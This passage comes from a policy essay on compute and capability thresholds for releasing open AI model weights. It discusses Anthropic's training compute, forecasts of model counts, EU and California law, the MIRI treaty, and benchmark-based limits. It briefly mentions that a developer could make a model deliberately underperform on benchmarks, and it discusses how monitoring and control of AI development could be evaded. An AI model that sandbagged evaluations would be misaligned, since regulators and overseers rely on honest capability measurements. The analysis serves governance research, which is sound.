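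### What the strongest models use

All these dates depend on how much compute the first model used, which companies rarely disclose. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave one of the few first-hand figures on December 4, 2026, in an article about whether pretraining loss could serve as a limit on AI development. He said Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said public estimates of the compute had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's summary of the article, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to fast algorithmic progress and thinks training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

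How much this changes depends on which models "most" leaves out. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) read the statement as covering Anthropic's frontier models for the most part, and noted Anthropic's remark that many used "considerably less". The post also reported a clarification on social media that the figure includes post-training. backslashN considered this very bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a smaller cluster might soon be enough.

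Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the compute behind frontier models, replied that the statement covers most models released during the year and need not include the strongest. It would still be true if Claude Mythos and Fable, which share one underlying model, had used more than 10^26, and Nesov thought Opus 5.5 probably had too. On this reading, the models below 10^26 are probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, possibly Opus 5.0, and presumably the cheaper models. Anthropic's statement doesn't list the models, so it doesn't settle the point, but Nesov's reading seems more likely because a company whose largest model was well below 10^26 could have written "all".

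Even so, Nesov had to revise an earlier guess that Opus 4.x took 3 × 10^26 operations. The confusion is partly about what counts as an operation. Chips typically do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's Rubin chips do it 4.4 times as fast. Nesov's old estimate was in 8-bit operations, and the new one assumes 16-bit training on roughly half as many chips. A threshold based only on the number of operations treats both formats alike, although an 8-bit operation is less precise and takes less hardware.

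The figure implies earlier dates for models like most of the 2026 Claude releases. Suppose one of them took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an example consistent with Anthropic's statement, and the compute needed to match it falls 10× a year. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then match it after about eight months, and one trained with 10^24 FLOP after about 20 months. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov supposes, models at those two thresholds could match it after about 18 and 30 months. Nesov also guesses that methods developed since Anthropic pretrained Fable 5.0 cut the compute needed by about 3×, so a new model of that level would still need about 10^26 FLOP.

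A threshold of 10^26, the number in California's SB 53 and several other American laws and bills, already appears to have slipped. Going by Anthropic's figure, most of its 2026 models were apparently too small to count as frontier models under California's definition, even though some of them advanced the state of the art. If a legislature had made 10^26 a release threshold in 2023, when the number appeared in the Biden order, Anthropic would have been free to publish the weights of most of its 2026 models.

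### Why the same number also covers more models

Developers' budgets have also been growing, which pushes more models above a fixed threshold. Gundlach and colleagues note that training compute has grown by seven orders of magnitude in about ten years, more than historical estimates of the gain from better methods.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They assumed that the compute available for AI work would grow about 4.1× a year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4× and 6.3×). They also assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divided this total among models of different sizes according to the pattern of past years. In 2023, for instance,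 models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of all training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table shows the median number of models above each threshold at the end of each year, with the 90% interval.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
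| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models above each threshold grows by a larger amount every year, but the percentage growth slows. For the 10^25 threshold, the median count almost doubles in 2025 and rises by about 40% in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contained every actual count. This is a weak test because the intervals are wide and the method takes its pattern of spending from the same years. Some actual counts were also close to the edge of the interval. The database leaves out models that aren't notable, so the median forecasts are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. But the forecasts also rely on public compute estimates, and if those are typically too high, as Kaplan believes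 they are for Claude, fewer models exceed 10^26 than the table shows. A law would also not cover the models available only in other jurisdictions.

These forecasts support a complaint from people who want less regulation. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He attributed the bill to Anthropic and wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that large laboratories could absorb the cost of complying more easily than smaller ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which reported this, put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. That estimate is hard to reconcile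 with Anthropic's figure, which puts a number of very strong models less than ten times above the threshold. A company training at 10^25 FLOP may be closer to the frontier than Sacks's argument assumes.

Because budgets grow and methods improve, a model just above the threshold in 2028 will be more capable than one just above it in 2024, but further behind the strongest models of its day. Whether the threshold is then too strict or too loose depends on whether one compares models with each other or with a fixed level of danger.

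This choice matters when regulators replace a fixed threshold with a relative one. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A regulator with limited staff might like that stability. But a release threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would rise with that run, which has grown about 4.5× a year, while the compute needed for each capability fell. If that compute fell 10× a year, a capability first reached by the largest model would enter the open tier after about 7 months, compared with 12 months under a fixed threshold that started at the same level.

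### Does it help that the strongest models stay ahead?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same investment. Because companies with the largest budgets also get better models, they tend to reach new capabilities first and can keep an advantage while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

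The formula is consistent with this if compute budgets keep growing. If the compute behind the strongest models grows by a factor h each year, a capability that first appears a year later initially needs h times as much compute and takes an extra ln h / ln r years to fall below the threshold. With h = 4.5 and r = 10, that is about eight months, so if a 2026 capability takes two years to reach the open tier, a 2027 capability takes about two years and eight months. The open tier keeps improving but falls further behind each year. The delay stays constant if the compute of the strongest models stops growing, and it shrinks if developers find ways to advance the frontier with less compute. Anthropic's figure for 2026 is a reason not to assume that the growth will continue.

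Pilz, Heim and Brown thought that the large developers would be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, so those companies should test for them and share what they find. They also thought governments should prepare for when many people have the same capabilities.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases a strategy on this delay in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that permanently stopping capabilities from spreading would require very intrusive controls, and that governments would do better to use the buffer to make society more resilient.

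By this standard, a fixed threshold only has to make the buffer longer. Without any release threshold, the best open models trail the best closed ones by three to four months, according to estimates by Raschka and Epoch AI. The calculations above suggest that with efficiency gains of 10× a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would lengthen that delay to about a year for a capability first reached at 10^26. A threshold of 10^24 would lengthen it to about two years, adding some 20 months. Even with gains of 60× a year, the 10^24 threshold would add nine or ten months.

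That gain requires nearly every country with a capable AI industry to apply the threshold. If only the United States and Europe adopted it, anyone could still download the best open models, which are Chinese, and the buffer would stay at about three months wherever the law set the threshold.

A longer buffer also helps only if defenders use it. In cybersecurity, a software company can search its own code with the strongest closed model and fix the vulnerabilities it finds before attackers get an open model of similar skill. But many hospitals and small utilities run old software that nobody updates promptly, so a year's delay may change little for them. Defenders also can't start preparing until developers notice what their model can do. If testers need six months to discover a dangerous capability, a one-year buffer leaves defenders six months.

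### Capabilities that stay dangerous

Comparing an open model with stronger ones is irrelevant if it has a capability that can do catastrophic harm whatever other models exist. Barnett argues along these lines in *The Closing Window*. If someone uses an open model to build a biological weapon, the danger depends on the pathogen and on whether hospitals and vaccine makers can respond in time, even if the newest closed model is more capable.

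Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help someone build a system that could, or be modified to do either. The last condition matters for a release threshold because people can fine-tune an open model indefinitely. Under this definition, regulators have to consider what anyone who downloads a model could turn it into, and a test on the day of release can't fully show that.

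The reasons for treating release as permanent are largely practical. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer shares a dangerous model with only a few people, authorities might be able to stop it from spreading, but *The Closing Window* points out that they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded the model, stopping them from running it could become impossible.

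Barnett classifies the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. Widespread untracked chips are "difficult" to reverse, while continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model are both "almost impossible". A slipping threshold involves both of the last two, because better methods let developers build a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and the rule then permits its release.

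Toner's approach is weakest for an open model that could do much of the work of AI research, because releasing it would shorten the buffers for other capabilities. The model would help its users find better algorithms, so the compute needed for every other capability would fall faster, and r would rise. If r went from 10 to 100, a rise chosen only for illustration, the remaining time for each capability still above the threshold would halve.

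The argument also has a weak spot in its timing. Barnett assumes that existing systems are not yet catastrophically dangerous, and so would let people keep running them. On that assumption, the slippage so far has done no irreparable harm, and open models under the threshold could reach a dangerous capability only after it had appeared at the frontier. Nesov made a related point to backslashN, that how bad the low compute figures are depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which nobody knows. If the compute required falls tenfold each year, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP holds for three years after the first such capability appears if that capability initially takes 10^27 FLOP, but for only one year if it takes 10^25.

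*The Closing Window* concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that researchers have no reliable way to recognise a point of no return in advance. Barnett takes this as a reason to act early. Someone who values open models could reply that the same uncertainty would justify a very low threshold forever, which would burden universities and small companies with no way to show that the burden was justified. That reply is fair for most of the yearly gains in small models, such as better programming and mathematics. For these, a slipping threshold mostly means that more people get a useful tool, somewhat later than the largest companies' customers.

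The case for a fixed threshold is much less convincing for a few capabilities, most clearly biological weapons, where defences take longer to build than the one to three years that a plausible threshold provides. Pilz, Heim and Brown come close to this view when they suggest that governments may have to intervene directly in the spread of particularly dangerous capabilities. A fixed threshold only delays the release of such capabilities, and if a government notices the danger too late, lowering the threshold affects only models that have not yet been released.

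## Can the threshold be lowered on a schedule, or held by restricting research?

Governments can change a threshold as it becomes outdated, or slow the research that makes it outdated. Lawmakers in the EU and California have provided for changing theirs, though neither threshold appears to have changed as of December 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) combines both approaches in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

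### Who can change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the article's thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it can adopt without proposing a new law. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could call for a change. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, 10^25 FLOP is an initial threshold that regulators should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

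The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes the aim of updating the threshold as continuing to single out the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read the Act in the same way, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a group that changes over time. A threshold that follows this group has to rise as long as the largest training runs keep growing, whereas a release threshold that keeps a given capability closed would have to fall.

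Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the European Commission planned to brief governments that September. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, although tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

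The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the amendment addressed practical problems such as missing technical standards. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 in Article 51, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, according to Maldonado. The threshold is part of the statute, so changing it presumably takes another act of the legislature. The Biden order had required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and Heim and Koessler wanted a review at least every couple of months. The requirement to update them ended when President Trump rescinded the order.

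New York revised its definition of a frontier model, but made it narrower. The RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and set a minimum compute cost of $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. The clause on distilled models would have been the more useful of the two for a release threshold, because distillation transfers abilities to models below the threshold without adding the teacher's compute to their total.

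By Bertuzzi's count, the EU threshold was based on technology that was about two and a half years old in April 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 10 each year over that period, a capability that existed when lawmakers settled on the threshold would have needed about 1/300 as much compute by the end of it. If the compute fell by a factor of 3 each year, the capability would have needed about 1/16 as much.

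### Up or down?

Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma over whether to lower or raise the threshold. When algorithms improve, developers need less compute for the same capability, so lowering the threshold at the same pace keeps it at the same level of capability. The reason to raise it instead is that a lower threshold also covers developers with smaller budgets. Start-ups and universities would then have duties that lawmakers designed for the largest companies, and regulators would have many more developers to supervise.

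They think algorithmic progress sets only the upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. A model with a given capability may become less dangerous over time, for example if AI helps defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, or if institutions get better at handling attacks. Regulators who set a low threshold as a precaution and later learned that the models above it posed little risk would also have good reason to raise it.

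Heim and Koessler also criticise Article 51(3) for mentioning hardware efficiency without explaining why it matters. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. Raising the threshold because chips have become cheaper therefore reduces compliance and oversight costs but accepts more risk. They also think the article omits two important reasons to change the threshold: better knowledge of which models are risky, and changes in how well society copes with them.

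Setting a threshold too high or too low is more serious when it governs release than when it governs reporting. A regulator who raises a release threshold too far can't recover the weights that developers publish before it is lowered again. If the threshold is too low, small developers can't publish their models, whereas a reporting threshold would only require them to file documents and run tests. A start-up might sell access to its model instead, but a university laboratory usually doesn't run that kind of business.

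A better argument for raising a release threshold than the cost of compliance is that keeping one developer's weights closed protects much less once many groups can afford to train the same capability from scratch. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run at around a million dollars. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would cost about that much after two years of 10× annual algorithmic progress, even if chips got no cheaper. Publishing the weights would still spare an attacker the money and expertise needed for training, so this argument weakens the case for a low threshold but doesn't eliminate it.

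### Lowering the threshold by formula

Lawmakers could avoid a yearly argument by writing a schedule into the law. If the threshold starts at T0 and falls by a factor s each year, then after t years it is

T(t) = T0 / s^t

With s = 10, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would drop to 10^24 after one year and 10^23 after two. Developers would know the threshold years ahead, and governments would have fewer chances to ask for a higher one. Heim and Koessler also consider thresholds that move automatically, but their examples are tied to the largest training run, so these thresholds would usually rise. They advise letting regulators correct even an automatic threshold.

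The schedule keeps the threshold at the same capability only if s equals r, the factor by which the compute needed for that capability falls. Otherwise, the threshold is wrong by a factor of (r / s)^t. The table shows the error after two years for rates within the 3× to 60× range that *The Closing Window* collects.

| Scheduled yearly fall | Actual fall 3× | Actual fall 10× | Actual fall 20× | Actual fall 60× |
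|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | correct | 11 times too high | 44 times too high | 400 times too high |
| 10× | 11 times too low | correct | 4 times too high | 36 times too high |
| 20× | 44 times too low | 4 times too low | correct | 9 times too high |
| 60× | 400 times too low | 36 times too low | 9 times too low | correct |

In the worst case in the first row, a schedule that started at 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 10^24 after two years, but by then the capability that lawmakers wanted to keep closed would need less than 3 × 10^21. The extremes are unlikely, but a smaller error could easily have happened already. Lawmakers who wrote a schedule in early 2024 would probably have chosen 3× a year, the standard estimate for language models. By 2026 Ho's central estimate, which includes post-training, was 10× a year. If that is right, their threshold would have been 11 times too high after two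 years.

A formula could use the latest measured rate each year instead of a fixed one. But the available methods give widely different rates even for the same period, and developers would have a reason to argue for the method that gave the slowest.

Another option is to leave the threshold alone and convert each developer's training compute to effective compute, the amount the developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. If a company's methods are five times as efficient as a reference recipe, its 2 × 10^24 FLOP training run counts as 10^25. The adjustment follows each developer's own progress, so it accounts for unusually good methods that an adjustment based on the average would miss.

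Heim and Koessler think effective compute is promising but recommend against using it in regulation for now. Researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use. Pretraining loss may be a poor indicator of a model's impact. Benchmarks of practical ability are more closely related to risk, but a developer can deliberately make a model underperform on them. Results also depend on how testers prompt the model and whether they test it before or after fine-tuning. Nobody can measure effective compute until the model exists. Outsiders may need trade secrets to check the figures, and publishing them could expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition.

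They suggest that a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, and the ECI now provides something like that basket. But when Ho and colleagues converted such scores into compute, they got rates of efficiency gain from 1× to 50× a year, which is too uncertain to justify banning publication. The adjustment also depends on how well the model performs, so it requires most of what a direct test of capability would.

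### Where a falling threshold ends up

Even if lawmakers choose the right rate, the threshold could fall within a few years to a level that a small cluster can reach. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 after 4.2 years if it fell 3× a year, two years at 10×, and 1.1 years at 60×. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

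By the same calculation, a single H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The summary puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a home computer could perform between 3 × 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP in a year. A 10^24 FLOP threshold that fell 10× a year would reach that level after two to two and a half years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

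This is a more immediate problem for a limit on training than for a limit on release. To enforce a limit on training, governments have to find every cluster that could exceed it. Publication is easier to see, because a developer who wants people to use a model has to put the weights where they can find them. But the model's training compute would be hard to check if the threshold were low. At 10^25 FLOP, regulators can compare a developer's figure with records from a large data centre. At 10^22, the developer may have trained the model on a few machines in an office, and regulators would mostly have to trust the developer's figure, which they wouldn't have if the model were published anonymously.

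A parameter threshold doesn't have this problem, since anyone can count parameters, but it would have to fall very fast. If capability density doubles every 3.5 months, a limit of 32 billion parameters would need to drop to about 3 billion after one year and under 0.3 billion after two. Factual recall barely improves at a fixed size, so models under the falling limit would reason as well as their predecessors but recall far fewer facts. To restrict reasoning, the schedule would therefore also restrict broad knowledge, which had hardly spread to smaller models.

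Lowering either kind of threshold also does nothing about weights that developers have already published. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. Both models are open, so a new threshold of 10^24 would not remove existing copies.

At best, a schedule stops the open tier from growing more capable than it was when the schedule began. If the threshold falls more slowly than methods improve, the open tier still becomes more capable. Lowering it faster provides a margin in case the estimated rate of improvement is wrong, but can't make the open tier less capable. Beyond that margin, a faster cut only keeps developers from publishing new models that are weaker than the old ones. This is a reason to start early, when the published models are less capable, and not to expect much from a steep cut made late.

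### The numbers in the MIRI treaty

Scher and colleagues designed the MIRI treaty to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. Its thresholds therefore limit training, whether or not the developer intends to publish the model. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce them.

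| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

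Developers would count operations either in the number format they used or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever total is higher. This removes most of the ambiguity that complicated estimates of Claude's training compute. The treaty would also require governments to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility within 120 days.

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, and it may be impossible to contain a dangerous model afterwards. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take either. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It therefore chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the compute used for some near-frontier models of 2025, which it didn't consider dangerous.

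The gap between the threshold and those models also has to allow for future progress. DeepSeek-V3, one of Scher and colleagues' reference points, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, that margin would be gone in about six months. MIRI imagined that the treaty would take effect one to two years after it was drafted, and acknowledged that models trained with 10^24 FLOP might be much more capable by then. It also noted that recent data suggested a rate much faster than 3× a year. So the threshold made sense as a precaution in 2025, but it would probably need to be lower for a treaty that took effect in 2027.

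The limits on training and on cluster size are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time. MIRI notes that a training run this long would be unprecedented and that somebody might detect it, but admits that a limit of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The long training time is a safeguard only if nobody hides a somewhat larger cluster. With 160 H100s the same training would take 73 days, and with 1,000 it would take about 12. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

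The treaty sets the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and because models trained at that scale had so far seemed harmless. Monitoring the runs between the two thresholds also helps the treaty's technical body detect progress made in spite of the restrictions. If models in that range improve faster than approved methods can explain, the body can adjust the thresholds.

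The 10^23 FLOP limit on further training matters most for open weights. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of those models would already be open. They think that stopping people from using these models is infeasible but that preventing large modifications is feasible. Ordinary fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3, at around 1% of its training compute, would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP and remain legal. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero took about a fifth of the pretraining compute, or roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is six times the limit. The limit is far stricter than the EU's rule of a third. However, 16 unmonitored H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a group could break the limit without assembling a cluster that the treaty covers.

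Unlike the EU's threshold, these thresholds could change quickly. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need approval from both the United States and China. The technical body could also test new models to check whether the thresholds were still right, and a conference would review the whole agreement every three years. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a fifth in thirty days and a thousandfold in three years.

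### Why the treaty also restricts research

A treaty that limited only training compute would have the same problem as any other fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues use the older estimate of efficiency gains, 3× a year, to show that the size of cluster governments have to monitor would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half years. At 10× a year, this would take 14 months. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

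They are also concerned about sudden jumps in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Steady progress would at least give governments some warning that the thresholds were failing, but a jump like that might not. Like Barnett, they also worry about a new kind of AI so efficient that compute thresholds would become obsolete.

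The treaty would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general models, if they would greatly increase capabilities or reduce the compute needed
- ways of spreading training over many small clusters or evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical division would sort restricted projects into those allowed under monitoring and those banned. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the work. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities. Developers training with more than 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check their code, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research.

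Nobody has measured how much restricting research would slow algorithmic progress, but even a partial slowdown could matter. If the compute needed for a given capability halved each year instead of falling tenfold, a model at the threshold could match one trained with 100 times as much compute after 6.6 years instead of two.

This part of the treaty would be hard to borrow for tiered openness because it fits a general halt much better than a rule about releases. The treaty halts the strongest models too, so nobody has a legitimate reason to look for better general methods. Under tiered openness, companies with closed models would keep looking for them to stay ahead. A government could let those companies do the research in secret and forbid only publication of the results. But staff change employers, outsiders can train small models on a closed model's answers, and foreign developers would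 keep publishing unless their governments joined.

### The objections

Verification may be the hardest practical problem, because a new training method can start with a few people and a small experiment, whereas chips are physical objects made in a few factories. The treaty relies on interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, inspectors inside some organisations, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is workable because the research depends on few people. They counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models and estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

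That count suits the treaty's purpose better than it suits a release threshold, because people at universities and minor companies also develop small open models. The Densing Law came from one such team. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have basic technical knowledge. They concede that a small group working on an alternative to deep learning with common hardware would be hard to find.

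States might also hide research from one another. Barnett points out that a government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into its classified programmes, which is a problem even if they contain no secret AI research, because rivals can't confirm that. He still expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He lists failed research restrictions as difficult to reverse.

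The objection from scientific freedom is that governments should not restrict research at all. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as necessary to prevent superintelligence. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow and point to precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

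These precedents offer limited support. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it. The United States used arms export rules to limit the spread of cryptography, but only until 1996. The Asilomar restrictions were voluntary. The relevant knowledge in AI is already widespread, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is a challenge.

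Keeping the restrictions narrow would also be difficult. The treaty's definition of methods for creating frontier models includes data curation, along with architectures and training algorithms. Xiao and colleagues attributed much of the rise in capability density to more and cleaner data. A university group that found a better way to clean training text might therefore be doing restricted research, although the same technique could improve a medical model.

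Governments might also abuse the power to track researchers and inspect computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these authoritarian risks but argue that superintelligence developed without such an agreement could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence, which they consider far more dangerous. That comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who only wants to keep biological weapons knowledge out of small open models has much less reason to accept the risk of abuse.

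AI systems that do research could undermine the restrictions altogether, because interviews and employment records can't show what a model is working on. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective if AI can automate the work. Scher and colleagues reply that governments should halt AI development before anyone trains such a model, because controlling how people run models is much more invasive than controlling training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Leading laboratories have since given models a growing share of their research, so governments would now probably need to monitor how people use existing models from the start of the treaty.

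Open weights make that monitoring much harder. The treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unsupervised, and Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster that small. Inspectors would not know if someone used an open model there for banned research. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would probably be sufficient only if governments adopted it soon.

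## Can the threshold be tied to capability instead?

A fixed limit on FLOP or parameters becomes less effective as algorithms improve because it restricts what goes into a model, while lawmakers care about what the model can do. A capability threshold would instead let a developer publish a model's weights only if tests show that its abilities fall below a set level. Nobody would have to lower this threshold as methods improve, since a model that reaches it stays closed whether it took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^23. But regulators need a measure of ability that they can trust and that developers can't easily manipulate. Proposals differ in what they measure and what they compare it with.

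### A maximum score on a benchmark index

The ECI is the closest thing to a ready-made scale. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A regulator could choose a cutoff score, test every model proposed for release on the same benchmarks, and allow the release of models that score below the cutoff.

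The table applies a hypothetical limit of 142.7, the score of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, to five open models. A lenient regulator would require only the best estimate of a model's score to be below the limit, while a strict one would require the whole 90% interval to be below it.

| Open model | Released | ECI (90% interval) | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | Publish | Publish |
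| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.7 (135.9–143.5) | Publish | Keep closed |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 (139.1–144.2) | Publish | Keep closed |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 (142.1–148.1) | Keep closed | Keep closed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | Keep closed | Keep closed |

The index catches models that a size limit would let through. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B are both small enough to run on a single gaming card, yet one comes within a point of o1 and the other probably beats it. But the uncertainty in the scores is a problem. The interval for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B is six points wide, which is about five months of progress at the frontier. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5, which is below o1, to 157.8, which is level with Kimi K3. A strict rule at least gives developers a reason to run more benchmarks, because more results narrow the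 interval.

The law would have to specify which benchmarks count. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of its benchmarks. This is useful for researchers, but it would let a developer submit only the tests that make a model look weak. A regulator would also have to freeze the list, or a model could cross the limit after publication because a benchmark was added.

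Companies already use such an index in their safety work. Anthropic's risk evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview tracked the progress of the company's models with a version that relies mostly on private benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page about the organisation on the same site, Anthropic's version and Epoch AI's aren't directly comparable. But they seem to agree fairly well on older models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article on pretraining loss, lists scores for seven models, all within about two points of Epoch AI's. This agreement is partly to be expected, since most of the models in Anthropic's version come from Epoch AI's public data.

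A common complaint about benchmarks is that they saturate, and MMLU is the standard example. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a rise from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4. Later gains were small: GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% a year later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it has learned the answer key. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

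Benchmark saturation matters less for a release threshold than for tracking the frontier. Ho and colleagues explain that a benchmark is informative about a model only when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. A regulator with a fixed limit needs benchmarks whose difficulty is close to that limit, and those stay useful after the strongest models have saturated them. They still become less reliable over time, because their questions end up in training data and developers learn which skills to train for.

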